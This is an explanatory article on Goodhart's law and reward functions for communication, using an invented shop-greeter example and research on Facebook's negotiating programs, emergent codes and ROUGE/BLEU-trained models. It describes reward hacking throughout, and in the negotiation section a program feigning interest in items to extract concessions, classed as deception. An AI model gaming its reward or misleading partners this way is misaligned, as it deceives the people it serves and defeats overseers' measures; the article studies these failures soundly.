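# Goodhart's law and reward functions for human communication

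## Goodhart's law and the shop that counts door openings

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure becomes much less useful as a measure once someone rewards people for raising it. The law comes from monetary economics and now matters a good deal to AI developers, because they train many of their systems by reward. A designer can reward a chess program for winning, but communication has no comparable score, because no instrument measures whether a listener has understood, learned something true or got the help they needed. Designers therefore reward something they can measure, such as task completion, similarity to human writing, thumbs-up ratings or sales. With enough training, a system can learn to raise that measure without communicating any better.

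### Where the law comes from

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed the effect while he was an adviser at the Bank of England, as he recounts in a memoir, *Whither Now?* (1997). In 1970 the Bank published his work on how much money people in Britain would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending, since interest rates alone should then keep the money supply in check. After the controls were lifted, broad money (which includes interest-bearing bank deposits) grew far faster in 1972 and 1973 than the estimates allowed. Goodhart attributes this largely to the banks, which now competed for deposits by offering better rates. Narrow money, which the Bank was not using as its main gauge, behaved as before. He found that in other countries, too, the relationship that broke down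 worst was almost always the one for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart joked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." In *Goodhart's law*, a short account posted on a central banking blog in 2018, he describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He adds that authorities want to show that they met their targets, so they may look away when the people they regulate manipulate the figures.

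The version most people know comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper on the growth of auditing in British universities, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her later version covers any measure and drops Goodhart's "tend to", which makes it broader and blunter than his.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a parallel law by studying social programmes, and arguably reached it first. His paper *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* came out in December 1976, but he had presented a version in Hungary in May 1974. Campbell's law holds that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the process it is meant to monitor. This distortion goes beyond Goodhart's remark, which concerns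 only a number that stops being informative. In one of Campbell's cases, a school programme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions on the final test. As a result, the scores no longer showed what the children knew, and lessons had been spent memorising answers.

### A greeter paid by the door

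A shop owner wants her customers served, but she cannot watch every conversation on the shop floor. She installs a device that counts each time the door opens and pays her greeter for each opening. The shop and all its figures are invented for illustration.

| What the greeter does | Door openings per hour | People served per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Greets passers-by honestly | 20 | 15 |
| Promises free goods that do not exist | 60 | 5 |
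| Walks in and out himself | 300 | 0 |

The owner chose to count door openings because every four openings meant three people served, as long as the greeter was honest. This is the kind of statistical regularity Goodhart had in mind. If the owner keeps trusting it, she will read 60 openings as 45 people served and 300 openings as 225.

The *true objective* is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. In the shop, it is customers served. The *proxy* is the measurable quantity that the designer rewards instead, which here is door openings. A *reward function*, such as the greeter's pay rule, gives each behaviour or outcome a number that training is meant to increase. Engineers can easily start treating the reward function as the definition of the task, which Karwowski and colleagues warn against in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They argue that nobody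 can in practice write a reward function that perfectly captures a complex real-world task, so it is often better to regard the function as a proxy from the start.

A *policy* is a system's rule for choosing what to do or say, and it may involve chance. Suppose the greeter tosses a coin each hour to decide between the honest greeting and the false promise. On average, this policy brings 40 openings and serves 10 people. Compared with always giving the honest greeting, it doubles the proxy and cuts the true objective by a third. This is *gaming*, or reward hacking, which means raising the proxy in a way that fails or harms the true objective. A proxy is *non-gameable* if no change of policy raises the expected score while lowering the true objective. The term for such a proxy in the formal literature is "unhackable", and mathematicians have proved that most proxies do not qualify.

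Suppose the greeter is now a program trained by *reinforcement learning*, a process of trial and reward that makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The program starts out honest 90% of the time, makes the false promise 9% of the time and walks in and out 1% of the time. After each round of training, the designer multiplies the probability of each behaviour by the number of openings it earned, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Real training methods are more complicated, but they also make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

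| Rounds of training | Honest | False promise | In and out | Average openings | Average served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 26 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 68% | 20% | 11% | 60 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 23% | 20% | 57% | 187 | 4.4 |
| 3 | 2% | 7% | 91% | 277 | 0.7 |

Three rounds are enough to turn a mostly honest greeter program into one that mainly walks in and out to open the door. This can happen without the program intending to cheat or knowing what the owner wants. It only has to try walking in and out occasionally, because door openings are rewarded and each round makes the rewarded behavior more common.

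In *imitation learning*, the designer instead trains a system to reproduce human examples, for instance by having it predict the next word of human text. A program that learned from recordings of honest greeters would be unlikely to walk in and out 300 times an hour, because nobody in the recordings did. But its training would also do little to make it better than the people it copied. If some of them had promised free goods, it would do so about as often.

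### Three repairs

The owner sees that the door keeps opening but the till is empty, so she improves her measure by installing a camera that counts each face once a day. The greeter stops walking in and out, because that now earns him only one point a day. The false promise still works, because every disappointed visitor is a new face. He can raise the count further by arranging for a tour guide to lead forty people in at the front and out at the back.

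So she pays the greeter for each purchase instead. A purchase is a much better sign that a customer has been served, and the shop may improve for a while. Then the greeter finds that three small receipts earn him three times as much as one large one, and that a friend can buy a pencil today and return it tomorrow. He also finds that people buy more coats when he falsely tells them the coats are waterproof. And he earns nothing for some honest help, such as sending a customer to the shop across the road for something his own shop does not stock. Language models trained to sell things are under the same pressure.

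Her last idea is to put a rating button at the exit, with a green face and a red one, and pay the greeter for every green press. This at least asks customers for their opinion. The greeter steers unhappy people to the side door, tells the rest that a green press enters them in a prize draw, and presses the button himself when the floor is empty. A more troublesome case is the customer he sends off in June, delighted with a coat that will leak in November, because her green press is sincere.

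*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case in Hanoi in 1902. French colonial officials, afraid of plague, paid rat catchers for each dead rat. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials paid for tails instead and opened the scheme to everyone. Soon people noticed live rats without tails. Some residents bred rats for the bounty and released them when the scheme ended, so the rat population surged.

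John and colleagues call the general pattern *proxy failure*. A regulator (the owner) has a goal and uses a proxy to reward or select agents (the greeter), which creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. By "failure" they mean any such divergence, even a slight one. They give three reasons why a regulator cannot just reward the goal itself. Many goals are impossible to observe directly. Nobody can foresee every way of producing the proxy, including the tour guide. And a regulator who wants to choose consistently between two options has to rank them, which ultimately requires one number. The last reason also applies to using the door, the till and the button together, since the owner still has to weigh the three readings into a single sum of pay. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he acknowledged that not everyone agreed.

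According to John and colleagues, the pressure appears when the proxy has consequences for the agents and there are many ways to affect it that partly bypass the goal. The agents need not intend this, and they find the same pattern in animal signalling and in the brain's dopamine system. The pressure does not always cause divergence, because a proxy may have a direct causal link to the goal that nobody can fake. Divergence is also limited when the regulator is itself under pressure. A shop owner who pays for door openings long enough goes bankrupt, but a government department or a university can keep a bad measure for decades.

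The owner might instead try to allow for gaming in advance. In *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, Hennessy and Goodhart (2023) study a prediction model that is trained on honest data and then used on people who alter their data at a known cost. For certain kinds of cost, they find a procedure that makes the predictions manipulation-proof by judging each candidate model on how well it would predict after people had manipulated their data as much as was worthwhile for them. The method depends on knowing the cost of manipulation. The owner could perhaps estimate that cost for the tour guide or the pencil. It is harder to estimate for lies, since a false sentence takes no more effort to say than a true one.

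### Four ways for a measure to break

People can use "Goodhart's law" to describe different kinds of failure, and a fix for one may not help with another. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial variants. These can all occur in the shop, and the first three can occur even if the greeter is honest.

Regressional Goodhart requires only noise. In the simplest model, M = G + noise, where M is the measure and G is the goal. The shop's door opens for customers, but also for the wind, the postman and bored children. Suppose the owner finds the busiest hour of the month and copies whatever the greeter did in it. That hour probably had more customers than usual, but probably also more accidental openings. If customers and accidents contribute equally to the variation, and both follow a bell curve, then an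 hour with 20 more openings than average had, on average, only 10 more from customers. Copying it still helps, but by about half as much as the owner would expect from the count.

Manheim and Garrabrant point out that no choice of measure avoids this unless the measure is exact. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) still think this is the easiest variant to beat, because someone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating an estimate on evidence. The harm depends on how the noise is distributed. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show that bell-curve noise produces only a very weak form of the law. But if the noise follows a power law, and so produces enormous values more often than the goal does, a higher measure goes with a *worse* result among the top scores. A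 door sensor that occasionally jams and logs ten thousand openings in an hour produces this more dangerous kind of noise, and the owner's list of best hours would consist mostly of hours when the sensor jammed.

Extremal Goodhart sets in when pursuit of the measure leads to conditions that nobody has observed. Suppose that the number of people served really depends on the number of visitors n as

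served = 0.8n − 0.0025n²

where the second term stands for crowding at the tills. With 20 visitors the formula gives 15 served. Between 10 and 30 visitors the share served stays close to three-quarters, so the owner has no reason to suspect a curve. Then she hires a brilliant and entirely honest greeter who fills the shop. The number served rises to a peak of 64, at 160 visitors an hour. At 300 visitors it is back down to 15, and the shop is serving no more people than it did on a quiet morning. To keep pushing beyond 160 is *over-optimisation*: training past the point at which a rising proxy score stops improving the true objective. Karwowski and colleagues often found this rise and fall when they trained on imperfect rewards in a wide range of simulated environments. The underlying rule may also change outright at some threshold, for instance if fire regulations oblige the owner to lock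 the door at 200 people.

In the causal variant, the person in charge breaks the link between the measure and the goal by acting on the measure. Door openings and service rise together in the shop because people who want to buy something cause both. The owner notices the correlation and installs an automatic door that opens for everyone who walks past. Openings rise sharply, but service doesn't change. Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give an example from language. Longer answers may tend to be better because an informative answer takes more words. A program that has learned to score answers partly by their length will favour longer answers even when they are no more informative.

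Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with his own aims, in this case the greeter. Once the owner pays him by the opening, he looks for a cause of openings that never varied before and so never showed up in her figures. He finds one in walking through the door himself. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. The false promise of free goods has the same motive and works by breaking the causal link between openings and sales, since it draws in people who never meant to buy. In 2022 Gao and colleagues thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and cautioned that their results might not hold for models that could.

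This variant is the hardest to repair because the greeter changes his behaviour the same afternoon the owner rewrites the pay rule. By contrast, she can discount for wind, which the pay rule doesn't affect, and she can stop filling the shop at 160 people.

### When the product is talk

Suppose the owner cares less about sales than about good advice, and so wants to reward the greeter's conversation itself. A program that plays the board game Go can score its own play by counting captured stones and territory. Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argue in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* that conversation has no comparable score: "There is no winning, as we might say". How a listener interprets a remark is not directly observable. They cite XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot whose developers measured it by the number of conversational turns per session, and they doubt that the resulting talk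 would impress anyone. A greeter paid by that measure would have a reason to prolong conversations even when doing so didn't improve the advice.

Landgrebe and Smith concluded that reinforcement learning could not produce convincing dialogue at all. Developers have since proved them wrong by finding a substitute for the missing score. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that it takes a person careful work to answer a question such as "How helpful is this response?" The company therefore trains a *reward model*, a second model that learns from human comparisons to predict which answer people would prefer, and uses its predictions as the reward. These predictions are a proxy, like the door counter, and OpenAI warns against optimising such a proxy too much.

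The measure stands in partly for what the listener understands. Suppose the greeter tells two customers that a coat keeps out the rain. One thinks he means a shower and the other thinks he means a storm. Both nod, buy a coat and press green, but he has informed one and misled the other. The owner could quiz customers as they leave, which would detect some of the difference, but then the greeter could coach them on the answers, as the contractors did in Texarkana.

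Talk can also influence the people who do the measuring. Walking in and out of the door raises the count without affecting the owner's judgement, and she can expose it with one look at the shop floor. But the greeter can tell a customer, just before she reaches the button, that he has given her the best price in town, and he can tell the owner that takings are down because of the weather. A customer may press green because a remark helped her or because it changed her idea of what counts as help, and the button records both the same way. If the owner asks the greeter which it was, she has to judge his answer, which can also influence her.

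## Rewarding task success: negotiating programs and invented codes

The shop owner could stop asking for opinions and pay for what the greeter's words achieve. Suppose a customer points to a coat on a poster, the greeter calls out a description to an assistant in the stockroom, and the assistant brings a coat. The owner pays them both if it is the right one. She no longer has to judge the wording, and flattery earns the greeter nothing. But after a month the greeter may be shouting "Seven!" for a long waterproof coat, a code that the assistant understands but a customer would not.

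Researchers have trained many programs this way, partly to study how language arises and partly in the hope of building machines that can talk with people. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) review 181 publications on the codes that programs develop while working together. They trace the basic design to a signalling game described by the philosopher David Lewis and warn that encouraging programs to communicate does not automatically produce anything like a human language.

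### How a referential game works

In a *referential game*, a speaker has to get a listener to pick out one object. One round might go like this:

1. The speaker sees two pictures, a dog and a cat, with a mark on the dog to show that it is the target.
2. The speaker sends a symbol, either "ka" or "po". Neither has any meaning at the start.
3. The listener sees the same pictures without the mark, receives the symbol and picks a picture.
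4. If the listener picks the dog, both programs receive a reward. If not, both receive a penalty.

Suppose the untrained listener happens to pick the dog 60% of the time after "ka" and 40% of the time after "po". The speaker then earns more reward by sending "ka" for the dog, so training makes that choice more common. This makes "ka" a better clue, so the listener earns more reward by picking the dog after hearing it. After enough rounds, "ka" always means the dog. If the listener had started with the opposite bias, "ka" would mean the cat, and the reward would be just as high.

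The proxy is the number of correct picks the speaker's partner makes. If the true objective is for people to understand the speaker, none of the four steps measures it.

### The negotiating programs

The best-known example of the resulting drift comes from a bargaining experiment at Facebook. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had two negotiators split a shared set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each side had its own secret values for the items, totaling 10 points, and no split could give both sides all 10. Both scored zero if they failed to agree or reported different deals.

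The researchers collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained a program to imitate them. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. They then had it negotiate with a copy of itself and trained it further by reinforcement learning. When a deal scored above the running average, the program became more likely to use the words that had led to it.

When the researchers updated both copies of the negotiating program, the language drifted away from English. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) reports that, in the programs' shorthand, "i i can i i i everything else" meant that the speaker would take three items and leave the rest. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explaining the drift: "There was no reward to sticking to English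 language."

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, treat this as a case of Goodhart's law. They discuss systems that act only by producing text, which many researchers had assumed could do little harm. They attribute much of the risk to *misspecification*, a gap between what a designer intends and what they implement. Facebook's researchers intended the programs to negotiate in a way people could understand, but rewarded them only for the deal they reached.

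To fix this, Lewis and colleagues stopped updating one of the copies, so the learner always faced a partner that had been trained on human English and could not adapt to a new code. They also trained the learner to imitate the human negotiations for one round after every four rounds of reinforcement learning.

According to Kahn, Facebook's researchers changed the set-up and carried on because they wanted programs that could negotiate with people, and a private language was useless for that. A company spokesperson gave much the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*. Many news reports suggested that the company had acted out of fear, which Kahn says was not the case. The Telegraph's headline was "Facebook shuts down robots after they invent their own language". The research paper mentions the drift only in passing, to explain why one copy stayed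 fixed.

The legend came back in early 2026, when agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, posted about wanting private channels. Kahn points out that these agents were no longer in training, so no reward was shaping their language. They were more likely imitating robots in science fiction, and Batra noted that their training text no doubt included coverage of his experiment. Some of the posts may not have come from agents, since a researcher linked two of the most viral screenshots to people marketing messaging apps.

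### Good English and a misleading score

With the remedy, the Facebook programs could negotiate with people in English. Lewis and colleagues also tried a planning method, in which the program drafts ten replies, simulates how the conversation would continue after each, and sends the one with the best expected score. They tested every version against the imitation program and people. The scores are out of 10 and count a failed negotiation as zero.

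| Version | Its score against the imitation program | Its score against people | People's score against it | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reward training | 7.1 | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57.2% |

The version with both methods outscored its human partners, 4.6 to 4.2, as Lewis and colleagues stress, but it did no better against people than the imitation program had. It improved greatly only against the simulated partner, from 5.4 to 8.3. Its human partners scored 1.6 points less on average than the imitation program's had, and the two sides' combined score fell from 10.5 to 8.8.

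The reason is that people walked away. The reward-trained programs tended to repeat the same demand every turn. This worked on the imitation program, but many people preferred zero points to giving in. Kenton and colleagues describe this as a general kind of misspecification, in which simulated people have quirks that real people lack, and a program trained on those quirks may do badly outside the simulation.

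Some programs also opened a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed their human partners. Lewis and colleagues suggest that such openings usually came just before the end of the human negotiations, so the programs had learned that they made acceptance more likely.

In another negotiation, the two hats were worth 5 points each to the program, and the four books and the ball were worth nothing. It first demanded everything except the ball. When the person refused, it "gave up" the books as well and took the hats for 10 points. *Deal or no deal*, Facebook's announcement of the research, calls this an effective tactic that people use regularly. Kenton and colleagues would class it as deception. They define a message as deceptive if the receiver's reaction benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the message meant something that is in fact false. Here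 the person reacted as if the program wanted the books. The definition does not require an intention to deceive, which makes it useful for programs, because a designer can look up what a program gains from a reply but cannot easily establish what it intends.

### What invented codes are like

The Facebook programs began with English and drifted away from it. In most emergent-language experiments, the programs begin with meaningless symbols, so the code they develop shows what the reward produces by itself.

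Human language is *compositional*, meaning that its parts have their own meanings and people can recombine them. Someone who knows "red" and "square" understands "red square" without having seen one. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a code would develop this property. One program saw an object with one of four colours, four shapes and four styles, for 64 possible objects. A second program had to find out two of these attributes by asking two questions, and each question and answer was a single symbol. Both gained 1 point if the final guess was right and lost 10 if it was wrong.

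With 64 symbols each, the programs got every training object right. But the answering program mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that worked like a serial number for the object. The programs guessed right only 25.6% of the time on objects left out of training. Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers, one for each attribute and one for each value. The programs instead found a code in which the second answer meant nothing without the first, and scored 38.5% on new objects. Each symbol acquired a steady meaning only when the researchers left the answering program 4 symbols and erased its memory between questions. The score on new objects then rose to 74.4%. The programs had perfect training scores with all three codes. The test used only about 13 new objects, so the exact figures are rough.

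The link between compositionality and handling new objects is weaker than this suggests. *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020) reports that codes can handle new combinations if training covers a large enough range of inputs, and that more compositional codes are no better at it. New learners do pick up more compositional codes more easily, but this doesn't benefit a pair of programs that only ever talk to each other.

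Invented codes can also reverse a basic pattern of human vocabulary, in which common words are short. In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2019) had one program name 1,000 inputs for another. The most common input came up 13% of the time and the rarest a thousand times less often. The programs succeeded more than 99% of the time, but they used long messages for nearly everything and the longest for the most common inputs. In one version with 40 available symbols, three-symbol messages could have distinguished all the inputs, but the programs' messages often reached the 30-symbol limit.

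Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener, which could distinguish long messages more easily even before training, while the speaker had no incentive to keep messages short. When they added a penalty for long messages, the human pattern began to appear. *Learning and communication pressures in neural networks* (2024), a review, describes similar success with learning biases modelled on human effort. People also drift towards longer messages in experiments that give them no reason to be brief.

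OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* describes the opposite problem, in which programs with large vocabularies used one symbol for a whole instruction, such as telling the red agent to go to the blue landmark. The researchers discouraged this by rewarding the use of words that were already popular.

### Why success does not select human language

The difficulty is largely that so many codes work equally well. If each of 64 symbols stands for one of 64 objects, there are 64 × 63 × 62 × … × 1 ways to pair them up, or about 10⁸⁹, and every one earns the full reward. The reward doesn't favor codes that people would find natural, so training settles on whichever code the programs happen to reach first. Human languages developed under further pressures. Speaking takes effort, memory is limited, and children and strangers have to be able to learn the words. Researchers can add these pressures one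 at a time, as they did with the length penalty and the erased memory, but then they are relying on the design of the experiment to produce a natural code, when people had hoped that rewarding task success would be enough.

Reward can even fail to produce a code. In *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward* (Capone, 2026), a speaker program studied examples of a rule for transforming a grid and described the rule in eight symbols to a second program, which had to apply it to a new grid. When simple and complicated rules were mixed, the speaker drifted towards sending nearly the same message for every rule. This failure sustains itself because the second program learns to ignore messages that carry no information, and then changing the message cannot increase the reward.

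The pair succeeded 2.3% of the time on new three-step rules. Success rose to 15.8% when Capone introduced the simple rules first, and he got about the same result by adding a reward for messages that depended on what the speaker had seen. Some other sets of rules never led to the collapse, and he could not predict which would. In a small pilot with two copies of a pretrained language model, the messages collapsed even when the simple rules came first, though the extra reward usually prevented it.

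### Form from people, use from reward

If reward cannot supply the form of human language, a designer can take the form from human text and use reward only to train the choice of what to say. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared several ways of doing this. They used a referential game with pairs of similar cartoon scenes, many showing two children called Mike and Jenny. They tested each speaker both with the listener it had trained with and with people.

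| How the speaker learned | Correct picks by its training partner | Correct picks by people |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 98% | 50% |
| Human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| Captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| Captions, then reward with a penalty for drifting | 79% | 69% |
| Fixed captioner, with reward choosing among its captions | 83% | 86% |

People choosing between two pictures would get 50% by guessing, so the speaker that scored best with its partner gave people no help in choosing. Reward also damaged a speaker that had already learned English. One of its descriptions began "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the word. The penalty in the fourth row is based on *KL divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It kept the speaker's choice of words closer to the original captioner's, but people still understood the result less well than captions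 written without reward.

The method in the last row keeps the two kinds of learning apart. A captioner trained on human descriptions writes 20 candidate captions for the target, and reward training never alters it. A second component then scores each caption:

score = (chance that the listener picks the target) × (chance that the captioner writes this caption)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the captioner has a 30% chance of writing "Mike is wearing a hat", but the caption fits both pictures, so the listener would be right half the time. Its score is 0.15. "Jenny is wearing a funny hat" has a 20% chance but would lead the listener to the right picture 90% of the time, so it scores 0.18 and is chosen. The reward trains only the speaker's estimate of the listener. Lazaridou and colleagues note that the captioner has no information about the task, so a more general language model might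 not produce a suitable candidate.

Some drift still remained. Lazaridou and colleagues distinguish three kinds. In *structural* drift, the grammar breaks down. In *semantic* drift, words change their meaning, as when one of their caption-choosing speakers used "tree" for the ground. In *pragmatic* drift, the sentence is good English and true of the picture, but the partner infers more from it than a person would.

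To isolate pragmatic drift, the researchers let a speaker program choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. In one round it chose "Mike has a hat". Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess, but the partner program picked correctly. The two programs had apparently settled on some extra meaning, perhaps that the hat was yellow or the picture slightly darker, which a designer would not have noticed by reading the messages. As the researchers let reward retrain more of both programs, the partner's success rose from 88% to 96%, while people's fell from 92% to 88%.

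The choice of listener therefore matters at least as much as the choice of words. Lazaridou and colleagues also trained a listener on informative human captions and then froze it, as Facebook had done with one of its negotiators. Most of the speakers they retrained with this listener did better with people, although one did slightly worse. A frozen listener cannot adapt to a private code, but it still only stands in for a person, and a speaker can learn to exploit its peculiarities.

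### Question answering as a test of communication

Stöpler, Asadli and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards*, used a frozen listener in a game without pictures to test whether communicative success could help a language model learn grammar, as it may help children. The speaker reads a passage and writes a summary. The listener, a model already trained to answer questions, sees only the summary and a question about the passage. The speaker's reward is the overlap between the listener's answer and the correct one.

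A speaker could win this game by copying out the passage, so the researchers added a cost for length:

score = (1 − λ) × answer overlap − λ × (summary length ÷ passage length)

λ sets how much brevity counts. Suppose a full summary is half as long as the passage and leads to an overlap of 0.8, while a clipped one is a fifth as long and leads to 0.6. With λ at 0.1, the full summary scores higher, 0.67 to 0.52. With λ at 0.5, the clipped one scores higher, 0.20 to 0.15. In other runs, the researchers replaced length with *surprisal*, which measures how improbable the text is under the listener model and rises when the grammar is odd.

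They first checked that the reward could in principle teach grammar. The more they scrambled the words of a passage, the worse the listener's answers became. But deleting all the function words, such as "the" and "of", made the answers only slightly worse, so the listener hardly needed some of the grammar the speaker was supposed to learn.

With no cost for length, the speaker's summaries grew from about half the length of the passage to more than 70%, and came closer to copying it. With a strong length cost, they became telegraphic, with many content words and few function words. The surprisal cost had much less of this effect. No version improved at grammar, measured either by errors in the summaries or by BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one. When the researchers started with a barely trained speaker,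 the reward never rose and the output turned into nonsense.

This is weak evidence against the general idea, because Stöpler and colleagues used a small model whose BLiMP scores were close to chance before they started, and they trained it for only 240 steps. But later work has found much the same. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes a small model trained first on conversations between children and caregivers, then by reinforcement learning to make the child's replies more fluent and fitting. Neither kind of training was enough to make the model communicative.

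*Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?* (September 2026) tested rewards based on how caregivers respond to children. None reliably improved the models' scores on BLiMP or a similar test, but the sentences the models produced became somewhat more grammatical. Rewards based on requests for clarification, the closest of these to a signal that a message had failed, gave a small improvement, and rewards based on acknowledgement gave no significant one. The strongest and most consistent gains came from rewarding structural alignment, roughly the reuse of each other's sentence patterns, which has more to do with the form of a sentence than with whether anyone understood it.

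## Rewarding resemblance to human writing

In the captioning experiments, people understood the programs best when the wording came from a model of human descriptions that reward training had not changed. A designer might therefore collect examples of what people wrote in a given situation and reward the program directly for writing something similar. This requires a numerical measure of similarity.

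### Counting shared words

BLEU, a score from machine translation, and ROUGE, its counterpart for summaries, both count the words and short phrases that an answer shares with a human-written *reference*. BLEU measures precision, the share of the answer's phrases that also occur in the reference. ROUGE originally measured recall, the share of the reference's phrases that occur in the answer. Many researchers now combine the two, as *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026) does for single words (ROUGE-1) and pairs of words (ROUGE-2). With one reference, the formulas are:

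ROUGE-1 = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the answer's single words that occur in the reference, p₂ is the share of its two-word sequences that do, and so on. The brevity penalty is 1 unless the answer is shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The coat will keep you dry in heavy rain", and this is true.

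| Answer | Words shared | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "This jacket is waterproof, so you can wear it in a storm" | 2 of 12 | 0.19 | 0 |
| "The coat will not keep you dry in heavy rain" | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.66 |

The false sentence shares nine of its ten words, seven of its nine pairs, five of its eight triples and three of its seven four-word runs with the reference. The product of those four fractions is 0.1875, and its fourth root gives a BLEU score of 0.66. The paraphrase shares no two-word run with the reference, so its BLEU score is zero. Adding more references can give paraphrases a better chance of matching, but the word "not" will still lower a sentence's score very little.

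### Summaries trained on ROUGE

In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a program to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The program first learned by imitating human summaries. The researchers then rewarded it with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the program's summary and the human one, with gaps allowed. For each article, the program wrote one summary by always choosing the most probable next word and another by sampling words according to their probabilities. If the sampled summary scored higher, training made its words more likely.

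They also tried a mixed objective that combined the ROUGE reward with continued imitation. Five people then rated each program's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 (out of 100) | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.3 | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| ROUGE reward only | 41.2 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| Both | 39.9 | 7.0 | 7.5 |

The program with the best ROUGE score wrote the worst summaries. Its summary of a Formula 1 race ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race." but still scored 50, while the mixed program's scored 44. The fragments presumably added a few more matching words. When the researchers used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

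Continued imitation repaired the grammar, much as a KL penalty does in preference training. The mixed program's lead over plain imitation is small enough to be due to chance, and its race summary still wrongly described two drivers from different teams as team-mates. The ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 in the paper's abstract can mislead readers, because the abstract then says that people found the summaries better, but the program with that score was the one people rated lowest.

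Recall is even easier to exploit when precision isn't also rewarded, because extra words can never lower it. In *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), a model that had to name people's emotions learned to list a great many, since each additional word was another chance of a match. The researchers added a length penalty. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model earned reward for writing critiques that covered the same points as human ones, so it wrote far too many. The researchers added precision to the measure, but after longer training the model began repeating identical critiques, so they also added a check for repetition.

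### When word overlap works

Results like these gave BLEU a poor reputation as a reward, but *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that BLEU can be used as a reward to train a modern language model to follow instructions. The paper first tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of chatbot answers for which a user had picked the better one. Given five reference answers written by other language models, BLEU matched the user's choice 74.2% of the time. A large reward model matched it 75.6% or 77.6% of the time (the paper gives both figures), and a rule that always picked the longer answer matched it 65.1% of the time.

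In one example, a user asked for the world's population in 2000 in two languages. The better answer had a BLEU score of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for the other, partly because it had the right headings and the correct figure, 6.1 billion. Two good answers to a factual question will often contain the same number, so BLEU can reward a correct answer even though it has no access to facts.

The researchers then trained three models on 5,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks. Each model wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made the answers with above-average BLEU scores more likely. The figures below are averages over four tests of instruction following, which another language model graded.

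| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation of the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

BLEU came close to the reward model and took much less computation. Random rewards barely changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so the gains came from BLEU. Two of the paper's co-authors also compared 120 pairs of answers without knowing which model had written each one. They judged the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% and 52.5% of cases.

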